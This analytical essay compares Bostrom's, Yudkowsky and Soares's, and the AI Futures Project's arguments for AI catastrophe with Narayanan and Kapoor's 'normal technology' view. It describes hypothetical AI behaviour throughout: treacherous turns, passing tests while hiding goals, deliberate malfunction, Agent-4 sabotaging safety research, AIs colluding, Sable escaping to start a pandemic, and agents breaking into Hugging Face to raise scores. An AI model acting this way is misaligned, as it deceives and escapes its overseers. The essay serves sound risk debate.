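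Bostrom's AI has common sense. *Superintelligence 12* describes an AI with the goal of making people smile, which ends up interfering with their facial muscles or brain chemistry. The AI is intelligent enough to know what its designers meant, but its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant. Similarly, a tax lawyer may understand exactly what legislators wanted and still use a loophole. Such an AI wouldn't run through red lights on its first errand, because it would know that doing so would get it shut down.

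Bostrom calls this failure *perverse instantiation*, in which the AI satisfies its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. He also describes *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns everything it can reach into equipment for pursuing its goal. Even a modest goal might lead to this. An AI with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made ten, so it always gains a little by building another device to count them. According to an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), these failures become disastrous because of the decisive strategic advantage. With that much power, an AI could do enormous harm even if the error in its goal were minor.

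The reading group wasn't entirely convinced. One member proposed the command "Make 10 paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people" or otherwise disturbing the world. He argued that if the AI can't understand the second half of that sentence, there is no reason to think it understands the first. Others pointed out that people *satisfice*, meaning they accept an answer that is good enough. An AI built to do the same could stop when it was 99% sure it had made ten paperclips.

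The first objection works against an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but Bostrom's problem is how to give the AI the intended goal, and that problem remains even if the AI understands the instructions perfectly. The second objection is stronger, since designers don't have to build a maximizer. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point when they recommend research into designs that are less likely to exploit a badly specified objective. Today's language models usually grasp what a person means from a few careless words, which also makes the literal-minded paperclip robot seem dated. This is good evidence against the kind of misreading that Narayanan and Kapoor attack, but much weaker evidence about what an AI with great power would try to do.

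### The treacherous turn

Narayanan and Kapoor then discuss a more sophisticated version of the fear, Bostrom's *treacherous turn*, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough.

Bostrom introduces his argument with a story in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the eighth chapter of his book. Driverless trucks and military drones cause some accidents early on. Engineers make them smarter, the accidents decline, and people conclude from years of real data that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it carefully in a sealed environment, where it behaves better the smarter it gets. Anyone who still objects has to contend with a long record of false alarms. So the researchers let the AI out, and in Bostrom's words, "we boldly go toward our doom."

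The people in this story follow roughly the staged testing that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Bostrom argues that such testing may produce the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their AI has dangerous goals, and that a safe AI would always pass their tests. If a dangerous AI would pass only 5% of the time, a pass cuts the risk to about 0.6%. If a dangerous AI is clever enough to pass 99% of the time, the developers learn almost nothing from a pass, because the risk is still 9.9%.

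Narayanan and Kapoor summarize this as a belief that deceptive alignment is a ticking time bomb. They answer, as the discussion of Carlsmith described, that deception is an engineering problem and that AI helps to detect it. This answer applies to an AI that is hiding something, but Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that involves no deception at first. In his example, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it can do this only by being helpful and charming. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Developers who had examined it the week before would have found no hidden plan, because there wasn't one. Limiting what the AI can access would still help here, since it would need a surgeon or a robot to implant the electrodes.

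In another, more far-fetched variant, an AI might not care about its own survival because it expects the engineers to build a successor with the same goals. It could then deliberately malfunction in an interesting and reassuring way, so that engineers studying the failure would trust the next system more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bad behaviour to lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign", but in this case the redesign would serve the AI's goals. The AI would have to predict the engineers' reactions very well, however.

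If Bostrom is right that a dangerous AI would behave well, then no amount of good behaviour can establish that an AI is safe, and some existing AI could already be dangerous and waiting to act. A fear that no observation could reduce would be a poor guide to policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to want research that could settle whether the risk is real.

Such research is possible if AI improves gradually, because systems should then attempt deception before they are any good at it, and researchers can study the clumsy attempts. Someone on Bostrom's side could see the deception already found in leading models as the first confirmation of his theory, and it can be both that and an engineering problem. A fast takeoff, however, would leave only days between clumsy and skilled deception, with almost no time to learn from the early attempts. The claim that deception is an engineering problem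 therefore depends a good deal on the case against fast takeoff, which "AI as Normal Technology" makes in a different part of the essay.

### Whether the two steps fit Bostrom better

These are the verdicts on Bostrom's eight claims. In the argument as "AI as Normal Technology" states it, the first step goes from capability to power, and the second goes from power to loss of control.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
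|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence is possible | Partly granted | Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep growing, but they find "superintelligence" incoherent as people usually conceive it. |
| 2. Quick takeoff | Omitted | Neither step has a timescale. The essay rejects fast takeoff elsewhere. |
| 3. Decisive lead | Merged | The first step doesn't separate having power from having more than all rivals together. |
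| 4. Superpowers | Merged, partly targeted | They belong to the first step. The essay's two predictions dispute parts of strategy and manipulation. |
| 5. Singleton | Omitted | The diagram is about AI systems in general and has no single winner. |
| 6. Orthogonality | Omitted | The second step needs it but doesn't state it. |
| 7. Instrumental convergence | Merged | It gives an AI a reason to gain power in the first step and to use it against people in the second. |
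| 8. Catastrophe by default | Omitted | The diagram stops at the loss of control. |

The two steps fit Bostrom's argument better than Carlsmith's. Bostrom's AI first becomes overwhelmingly powerful and only then does harm, which is the order in the diagram. The diagram's "may" also suits a conclusion about a plausible default. Bostrom holds the view that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to their opponents, which is pessimism about the first arrow followed by reliance on alignment. He divides ways of controlling a superintelligence into limiting what it can do and shaping what it wants. On Betz's map, limiting it is unreliable because a superintelligence would see ways to affect the world that people don't. Shaping its motives is therefore the only method with a chance of preventing a takeover.

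The fit is still imperfect, because the AI in a treacherous turn usually has the wrong goals before it has power. Those goals lead it to behave well during tests and to seek more power, and the visible harm comes last. As in Carlsmith's argument, alignment would have to succeed while the system was still weak. The same is true of the sponsor's AI, since its designers gave it the wrong goal on the first day and the goal happened to look right for years.

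The omission of takeoff speed weakens the comparison most. Bostrom is pessimistic about the first arrow largely because he thinks an AI could complete that step faster than institutions can react. Slow adoption and trust that grows in stages are good safeguards against an AI that takes twenty years to become superhuman, but they do very little against one that takes a weekend. Against the faster AI, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on downstream defences that were already in place.

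Much of the disagreement goes away if the takeoff is slow. Bostrom expects several projects to advance together in that case, and he devotes a chapter to worlds with many competing AI powers. He still finds plenty to worry about in them, but no single AI can impose its goals on everyone by finishing first. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence don't depend on the speed of the takeoff, so an AI with the wrong goals would still have the same reasons to want power, but it would have to get it while rivals and governments were watching.

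## Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from wrong goals

Bostrom's argument loses much of its force if AI improves slowly, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that theirs doesn't. They argue that today's methods will give a superintelligent AI goals nobody chose, and that people can't find out whether they have solved this problem until a mistake would be fatal.

Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put a short version of the argument, *The Problem*, on its website in February 2025. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it, and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out that September, five months after "AI as Normal Technology".

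Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to have debated Narayanan and Kapoor directly. The closest exchanges are debates between Narayanan or Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project, which the project lists in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, a journalist compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book with the normal-technology view and found it hard to hold both in mind at once. The disagreement is easier to see one premise at a time.

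### Four premises and a policy

MIRI makes five numbered claims, slightly reworded here:

1. AI capability won't stop at the human level.
2. Artificial superintelligence is very likely to behave as if it has goals.
3. It is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.
4. Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

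Only the first four are premises about the danger. A person could accept all four and still oppose a ban on superintelligence because they think governments couldn't enforce it. Someone else might put the chance of extinction at 10% and think that is enough to justify a ban.

The premises have to be nearly certain to support Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments don't act soon. Soares has said "above 95 percent", and Yudkowsky 99.5%. For the product of four premises' probabilities to reach 95%, they have to average almost 99% each, which is higher than "very likely" usually suggests.

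The book's conclusion is also conditional on superintelligence being built with "anything remotely like current techniques", according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). Yudkowsky thinks people could in principle align a superintelligence, and he would like them to have one eventually.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No human-level ceiling | Partly granted | Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will keep growing, but not that AI will surpass people at everything. |
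| 2. Goals | Omitted | The diagram has no place for a system's goals. |
| 3. Wrong goals | Merged | The second step includes the failure of alignment, but not how training could produce the wrong goals. |
| 4. Lethal danger | Partly targeted | The essay disputes an AI's ability to take over. The two steps leave out its motive and the deaths that would follow. |
| 5. Policy | Not a premise | The essay argues against similar policies separately. |

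### What the concession about capability covers

MIRI's evidence for the first premise comes partly from games. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the worst human professional to never losing to the best. MIRI also sees no reason for progress to stop at the level of the human brain. Evolution had to limit the brain's size so that babies could fit through the birth canal, but engineers can make an AI bigger by connecting more chips.

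Narayanan and Kapoor grant only part of the premise, that capability will keep growing. In defending the premise, MIRI also claims that AI will substantially surpass people in *all* capacities, and that this will happen soon after it reaches human-level generality. Narayanan and Kapoor accept neither claim.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Two descriptions from Yudkowsky and Soares might illustrate this. The first is an AI "smarter than humanity collectively". If humanity's abilities include its tools, as Narayanan and Kapoor insist, no AI can surpass humanity while people can use that AI, just as a crane can't lift more than the company that owns it. The second is an AI that exceeds every person at almost every mental task. This is coherent, but Narayanan and Kapoor would call it impossible if the tasks include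 predicting elections, where chance limits how well anyone can do.

The crane adds to the company's strength only while it does what the company wants. The two sides disagree about whether people would be able to use a superintelligent AI, and a definition can't settle that question.

MIRI also gives a minimum description of superintelligence that doesn't rank minds by intelligence. It asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. Each week they would do almost two hundred years of thinking. MIRI calls this two hundred years of scientific *progress*, but then admits that experiments would slow the scientists down. If a tenth of the time in ordinary research goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, thinking 10,000 times faster makes research only about ten times faster, or about a hundred times faster if the share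 is a hundredth.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to plan carefully, simulate what it can, and build tiny machines that run experiments quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the outside world to hold it back much more than MIRI does. Still, even a tenfold gain would be enormous, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require an AI that is better than humans at everything. Sable, the AI that takes over the world in their book, is only moderately superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about superintelligence and still have to address an AI like Sable.

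### From long tasks to lasting goals

MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean persistently changing the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome. This doesn't require feelings. The chess program Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent, and when one plan fails it finds another. MIRI argues that an AI would need similar persistence to manage a large engineering project, because things constantly go wrong. Companies want AI that can do such work, so they are likely to make it persistent, whether or not they think of that persistence as a goal.

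The danger comes from what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An AI might treat anyone who wants to shut it down or change its goal as an obstacle to that goal.

Stockfish is a better example of the first half of this argument than of the second. It plays relentlessly until the game ends, but does nothing to stop anyone from switching off the computer. An AI could likewise work persistently on a bridge design for a week and then stop. MIRI says long-term problem-solving is "essentially the same thing" as goal-oriented behaviour, but an AI can stick to an assignment without having goals about what happens afterwards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to raise their test score are better evidence than Stockfish, because their persistence took them well outside their assignment.

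Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss premise 2 directly. They expect people to specify tasks and oversee the results wherever one AI system hands work to another. That would limit how much any system had to pursue on its own, unless companies find the handovers too slow.

### Goals that nobody chose

Premise 3, on wrong goals, rests on the distinction between *outer alignment*, which is choosing the right goal for an AI, and *inner alignment*, which is getting a particular goal into it at all, even an imperfect one. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more fundamental problem, because nobody can yet reliably give an AI the goal they choose, so a badly specified goal is not the main danger.

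Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, not by writing goals into it, and several different goals could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company trains a customer-service AI on ratings from customers. The AI might learn to help people, to get high ratings, or to make people stop complaining. All three goals could lead to similar behaviour until the AI found a way to get high ratings without helping anyone.

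Yudkowsky and Soares consider evolution the best example of this gap. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, but people don't want that above everything else. Among other things, they want sweet and fatty food, because those tastes used to be a good sign of nutrition. People later invented junk food, which has the tastes without much of the nutrition. MIRI expects an AI to learn similar stand-ins for what its trainers reward and, once it is clever enough, to find ways of satisfying them that don't give its trainers what they wanted.

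Kraus objects that nobody supervised evolution. AI engineers can pause training, set clever tests and change what they don't like, and they work for companies that have to sell useful products and obey the law. This considerably weakens the analogy between evolution and AI training for wrong goals that engineers think to look for. The objection is weaker for goals they haven't thought of, or for an AI that has learned which answers its testers want. It gives good reason to doubt that premise 3 is nearly certain, but it doesn't make the premise unlikely.

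The direct evidence in MIRI's statement is also limited. It cites Anthropic's 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents", in which an AI hid instructions from its evaluators. The researchers had put those instructions there themselves, so the experiment is evidence that an unwanted goal can survive testing, but not that ordinary training will produce one.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor don't really answer premise 3. They define misalignment broadly enough to include an AI that learned the wrong goal, but then say that a misaligned system works as designed or commanded. The AI in MIRI's argument has learned something other than what its designers asked for, so it belongs with what Narayanan and Kapoor call accidents. When they discuss accidents, however, they defer the case of an escaped, self-copying agent to the discussion of misalignment, which they blame on badly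 specified objectives, so neither discussion addresses inner alignment.

With their paperclip robot, Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore responding to a disaster that MIRI doesn't expect developers to be able to cause. They come closer to addressing MIRI's argument when they discuss AI that only seems aligned, but they explain how to detect it, not where its goals come from. They may not need to explain that, because they already doubt that alignment can be the main defence. They could accept premise 3 and rely on stopping the AI from doing much harm.

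### Why wrong goals would be lethal

MIRI divides premise 4 into a motive and an ability. For the motive, it relies mostly on Bostrom's point that an AI with almost any goal could use the resources people depend on. It adds that the AI might want to prevent people from building a rival. Even if the AI ignored people, heat and waste from its factories could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

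One hopeful reply is that an AI would gain by trading with people. Under the principle of comparative advantage, even a country that is better at everything benefits from leaving some work to a less productive country. MIRI answers that the stronger party trades only if it can't gain more by force, and that people didn't keep trading with horses once they had cars.

MIRI's definition of superintelligence makes the ability half of the premise too easy to establish. An AI that surpasses people in *all* capacities, explicitly including military ones, can defeat them more or less by definition. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accused the book of a linguistic sleight of hand, and this definition is open to the same charge. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is useful here because, under it, MIRI must explain how an AI would get the power of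 an army and not just the skill.

Yudkowsky and Soares's most detailed explanation is the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that each step suggests a defence, such as tighter security at AI companies and laboratories. He also finds it implausible that nobody in the story suspects a rogue AI. Hugging Face, for one, suspected an AI agent early on when it came under attack. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the scenario isn't a prediction and that events could go many other ways. That is reasonable, but it makes the story weak evidence that an AI would succeed.

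In response to the idea of controlling AI without aligning it, MIRI accepts that people could make a misaligned superintelligence harmless by burying it underground with no network connection, but argues that it would then be useless. People build AI to change the world, so they give it the access it needs to do that. This is a strong argument against expecting companies to keep AI isolated, but it doesn't address partial restrictions, such as letting an AI design a drug but not order the ingredients.

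### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their main answer to gradual testing in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. They distinguish the time before any AI is able to kill everyone or resist correction from the time after, when one could if it preferred to. They argue that developers have to align AI in the first period with methods that will still work in the second, under conditions the developers could never fully test.

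Suppose a country is thinking of making a man named Bob its dictator. It might first make him the mock dictator of a town to see whether he abused his position. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. This would be true even if Bob weren't plotting anything, because he might not know himself how he would behave.

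Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI weak enough to be fooled isn't the one that matters. Researchers could also read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would depend on a theory of how its mind changes as it becomes more capable. They couldn't completely test that theory beforehand. A plan to have several superintelligent AIs police one another would also depend on a theory that couldn't be completely tested beforehand.

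This challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a speculative risk, one that further research could show to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Yudkowsky and Soares think the crucial measurement for AI can't be made safely, because it means giving a superintelligent AI a real chance to take over.

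Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect warnings to help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they suggest that AI escape attempts may improve so gradually that no single attempt seems new. In *Won’t there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they add that a warning doesn't help people who don't know how to respond to it. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident are evidence that developers aren't completely indifferent to warnings, though pausing is easier than repairing an AI's goals.

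### The case against a single jump

The best reply from the normal-technology side is that people won't jump from harmless AI to all-powerful AI. Each system will be only slightly more capable than the last, so what engineers learn from one should mostly apply to the next. Kraus complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never clearly explain why they expect a sharp break between earlier and later systems. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) supports the idea that lessons will carry over if future systems are mostly scaled-up versions of today's. But the post also says that safety methods that show no sign of working now probably won't work later.

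In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their concerns "do not depend on whether progress is fast or slow". They are right that even with gradual progress, if no AI can take over today and some AI can in twenty years, there has to be a first one that can. But gradual progress makes the first dangerous AI much more like the last safe one, which makes the tests more informative.

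Their own comparison with physics illustrates this. They imagine scientists who know only Newton's laws and have to send a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light. The delivery would fail because Newton's laws are inaccurate at such speeds. But if the scientists had first sent faster and faster probes, they would have seen the error growing long before it ruined anything. Newton's formula underestimates momentum by about 0.005% at one hundredth of the speed of light, 0.5% at a tenth, and more than half at nine tenths.

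People might not get this kind of warning about an AI's motives. An AI that would try to take over with a 60% chance of success may do nothing at 20% or 40%, so its behaviour could change suddenly even though its abilities grew smoothly. A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* grants that an AI might try with a 10% chance if it expected more powerful AIs to come later, and that its failure would warn people. But the commenter still considers a 95% chance of success a significantly new situation.

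Narayanan and Kapoor's other reply would be that people can make sure no AI ever has such a good chance. A country that worries about Bob doesn't have to predict how he would behave as dictator if it has courts, elections and a divided army to stop anyone from becoming one. Similarly, defences outside the model determine how capable an AI has to be before it could take over. If an attempt has to get past five independent defences, and each stops 80% of attempts, about one in 3,000 succeeds. If all five rely on the same AI model and the attacker can fool it, close to one in five could succeed.

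Because Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to grow indefinitely, they need these defences to keep improving. They would have to show that the defences work against AI that is trying to beat them, and that tests on one model predict how well the defences will hold against the next. Correct predictions across several generations of models would be far more convincing than a long record of safe products.

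Yudkowsky and Soares would need to show that alignment methods fail abruptly in ways that tests on the previous model couldn't reveal, or that AI behaves very differently when a real opportunity appears. Researchers can look for both on a small scale. If Yudkowsky and Soares dismissed every reassuring result because the AI was too weak, they would invite the complaint in the title of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Those three are hardly neutral, since they were answering claims that their own work will destroy the world, but they are right to ask for evidence. In *More Was Possible*, Collier makes a related complaint that the premises of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "aren't fully explained".

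### Stopping before the first step

Yudkowsky and Soares fit poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's description of opponents who give up on the first step and rely on alignment at the second. They are pessimistic about both steps, and doubt that even a well-funded crash programme could solve alignment in time. They want to stop capability from growing, the option the diagram leaves out.

MIRI proposes an effective worldwide ban on superintelligence until people know how to align it. As a first step, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking advanced chips, confining frontier AI work to a few monitored places and preparing to shut that work down. MIRI hopes for support from people who worry about smaller emergencies, such as AI programs that get stuck in a loop and clog the internet.

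Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about those emergencies, but they would be reluctant to confine AI to a few places. In "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that defending against superintelligence means concentrating power, while defending against people who misuse AI means dispersing it. MIRI's off switch could make a takeover less likely but still leave everyone more dependent on whoever controls it.

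## The AI Futures Project's argument from self-improving AI

The AI Futures Project's argument depends on how fast AI improves, while Yudkowsky and Soares say theirs doesn't. The project's *AI 2027*, which came out two weeks before "AI as Normal Technology", is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI that can do AI research. Each model helps to build a better one, and in 2030 a descendant of these models wipes out humanity. In an alternative ending, OpenBrain slows down and people survive.

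The year in AI 2027's title was its authors' single most likely date, and their median estimates were somewhat later. By November 2025, three of them had medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do. An uneventful 2027 would therefore count against the schedule much more than against the argument from self-improving AI.

### The premises behind the story

A story has to choose one event at every point, even when its writers think several others are plausible. *AI 2027* also comes with separate forecasts and a list of eight "takeaways", in which the AI Futures Project makes general claims directly. Readers can use these to distinguish what the group asserts from what it invented for the plot.

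| Claim | Stated or inferred | Verdict on the two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI automates coding, then the rest of AI research | Stated, with forecasts | Omitted. The diagram takes growing capability as given, whatever causes it. |
| 2. Progress compounds, and superintelligence soon follows | Stated, with forecasts | Omitted. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute it elsewhere. |
| 3. The AI has goals its developers didn't intend | Stated as a possibility. The particular goals come from the story. | Merged into the second step. |
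| 4. Rivals cut corners on safety because they are racing | Stated | Omitted. The essay discusses races but excludes military AI. |
| 5. People give the AI wide authority | Stated in general. Their reasons for ignoring the warnings are inferred from the story. | Targeted |
| 6. People permanently lose control | Stated as a result of claims 3 and 5. The extermination comes from the story. | Targeted |

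The AI Futures Project doesn't hold these claims with equal confidence. In its takeaways, it writes that AI companies "may" automate their research by 2027 and that superintelligent AI "might" develop the wrong goals. But it also writes that superintelligent AI "will" dictate humanity's future and that an international race "will" lead to cutting corners. It is therefore most confident about the link from capability to power, which is the link Narayanan and Kapoor most want to break.

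The takeaways include a danger that doesn't require misalignment. A small group that controlled an obedient superintelligence could seize total power and keep it without needing anyone else's loyalty. Even in the story's happier ending, a committee of executives and officials holds that power and happens to use it fairly well. The two steps leave out this danger because the people in charge never lose control of the AI.

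### A century of research in a year

The forecasts measure self-improvement with an *AI R&D progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster a company improves its AI software with AI's help than without it. If a company uses AI to do in one week what would otherwise take five weeks, the multiplier is 5.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster and at a low enough cost to run many copies. They estimate how long people would take to reach each later milestone without AI's help, and how much AI would shorten that time.

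| From | To | Time for people alone (median) | Multiplier, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | AI as good as the best AI researcher, but faster | 4 years, unless the coder can already do it | 5 to 25 |
| That researcher | AI vastly better than the best AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 |
| That better researcher | AI vastly better than the best person at every mental task | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 |

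Crudely adding up the medians gives 118 years of human research, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to complete in about a year. Their estimate depends on the multiplier rising along the way. If it stayed at 5, the same research would take almost 24 years, which would leave institutions a good deal of time to react.

The AI Futures Project accounts for bottlenecks. It guesses that a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. Later in its scenario, 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 each think about 50 times faster than people. They too are short of computing power for experiments, so their work makes software progress only about 50 times faster. The project also expects diminishing returns, which faster researchers would reach sooner.

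These numbers are very uncertain. For the last milestone, the 80% range for how long human research would take runs from 2.4 years to a million years. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In a note they added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland said that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The model is useful for showing what a fast takeoff would require, but it is weak evidence that one will happen.

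### Authority that people hand over

Agent-4 develops the wrong goals before it has much authority. OpenBrain trains it mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and can check its honesty only in a fairly narrow area, so it learns to look honest everywhere else. It comes to treat the company's rules the way a chief executive might treat tiresome regulations.

The AI Futures Project calls this account speculation, and its *AI Goals Forecast* lists several other possibilities, including that the AI ends up with the goals its developers intended. The story also assumes that by then AI no longer reasons in text that people can read. If it still did, the AI Futures Project says, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

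In the story, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and a newspaper publishes their memo. But the evidence is inconclusive, and a Chinese company is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the government, and the armed forces then deploy it too, out of fear of China.

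Agent-5 gets most of this authority through ordinary lobbying and good advice. The AI Futures Project says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This part of the story would therefore be plausible even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI won't outdo trained people at persuasion.

"AI 2027" dates the loss of control to the end of 2027. People could probably still switch the AI off at that point, but Agent-5 takes care not to give them a reason to. The AI doesn't start killing people until mid-2030, after years of prosperity in which almost everyone has come to trust it.

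The AI Futures Project's argument is closer than Carlsmith's to the diagram in "AI as Normal Technology", because people hand the AI most of its power and lose control afterwards. Slow adoption is therefore a relevant reply, but the argument only requires a few organizations to move quickly.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander's reply to "AI as Normal Technology," written for the AI Futures Project, centers on self-improvement, which he called "our key point of disagreement." He complained that the essay treats it as a side issue. He expects the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

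Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence about slow adoption from unusually careful institutions, such as hospitals. In *AI 2027*, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages, from invention to diffusion, usually involve different people with different reasons to hesitate. But a company that improves its models by using them can go through the early stages in-house.

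He also rejects the idea that real-world learning puts a fixed limit on how fast AI can progress. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so he thinks the delay came from how much data today's AI needs, and that better AI might need less. One reader replied that people may learn to drive quickly because evolution has already given them most of the necessary abilities, which engineers might not be able to copy. Either way, the example of teenagers shows that fast learning is possible, but it doesn't show that AI research will achieve it soon.

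Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees, but points out that Mount Everest's slope is also gradual if you measure it a millimetre at a time, and nobody would want to ski down it. Gradual growth can still be too fast for institutions to keep up with.

Alexander values control as a temporary measure, and says a mediocre control system helps people survive in the story's slower ending. But he doubts it would work against AI much more capable than people. Good passwords stop ordinary criminals, he argues, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal. If the defenders' AI is misaligned as well, he sees no defence, because the AI systems on both sides could make a deal. In the story, the American and Chinese systems do this and design a joint successor that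 serves neither country.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider it a crux

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their overall view doesn't depend on whether AI improves itself, because self-improvement can't remove the external bottlenecks to "building and deploying" powerful AI.

The words "building and deploying" cover two objections. A bottleneck to building would prevent a jump in capability. For example, an AI might need experience in real workplaces that it can't get inside a data centre. A bottleneck to deploying would leave a very capable AI without much power, because nobody had given it money or access. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the field is nowhere near self-improvement, and that AI researchers may be especially bad at finding new approaches because so many of them work on the popular ones.

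They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves self-improvement. This is in slight tension with their claim that self-improvement isn't a crux. The two are compatible if self-improvement would only lower their confidence, but the footnote still concedes part of Alexander's point, since it is hard to see why better AI research should make them doubt their thesis if everything that matters lies outside the AI.

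Self-improvement is therefore a premise that the diagram omits and that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute indirectly, by denying that it would have the consequences Alexander expects. The omission wouldn't matter if self-improvement were just one more way for capability to grow, since they accept that capability will grow indefinitely. But the AI Futures Project's argument requires capability to grow faster than institutions can respond, which Narayanan and Kapoor haven't granted.

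### Two conditionals

The dispute is easier to follow as two if-then claims:

- If AI takes over the research that improves AI, capability will jump.
- If capability jumps, power will follow.

The AI Futures Project's argument depends on both claims, so Narayanan and Kapoor need to refute only one. They doubt both but mainly dispute that a jump in capability would lead to power. Alexander spends much of his reply defending the possibility of such a jump, which helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor felt he was talking past them. His points about who adopts AI do address power, however.

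The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model did, in large part because the project now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. According to a passage quoted in a discussion on Second Thoughts, the project estimated that AI was progressing about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, but that AI's contribution to speeding up AI research was only 17% of the prediction.

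In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

That combination isn't surprising. Suppose the 26% is a share of total working time, and AI does that part instantly while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then goes only 1.35 times as fast, and even with 70% automated, only 3.3 times as fast. As with MIRI's fast-thinking scientists, the part that nobody can speed up limits the overall speed. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so a small speed-up today is compatible with a large one later, and equally compatible with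 Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the last few tasks will be hard to automate.

The lack of a doubling also doesn't contradict the original schedule. In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's software research 50% faster in early 2026, and the pace doesn't double until about the end of that year. Anthropic's figures are better evidence that AI is starting to contribute to AI research than of what happens once it does nearly all of that research. A stronger test would compare the rate of progress before and after that point, with the supply of computing power held constant. If the rate barely rose, that would be strong evidence against the claim that capability will jump.

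### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised not to find any. That November, they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), in which they agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. Until then, they expect that automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. Both teams would therefore have predicted Anthropic's result.

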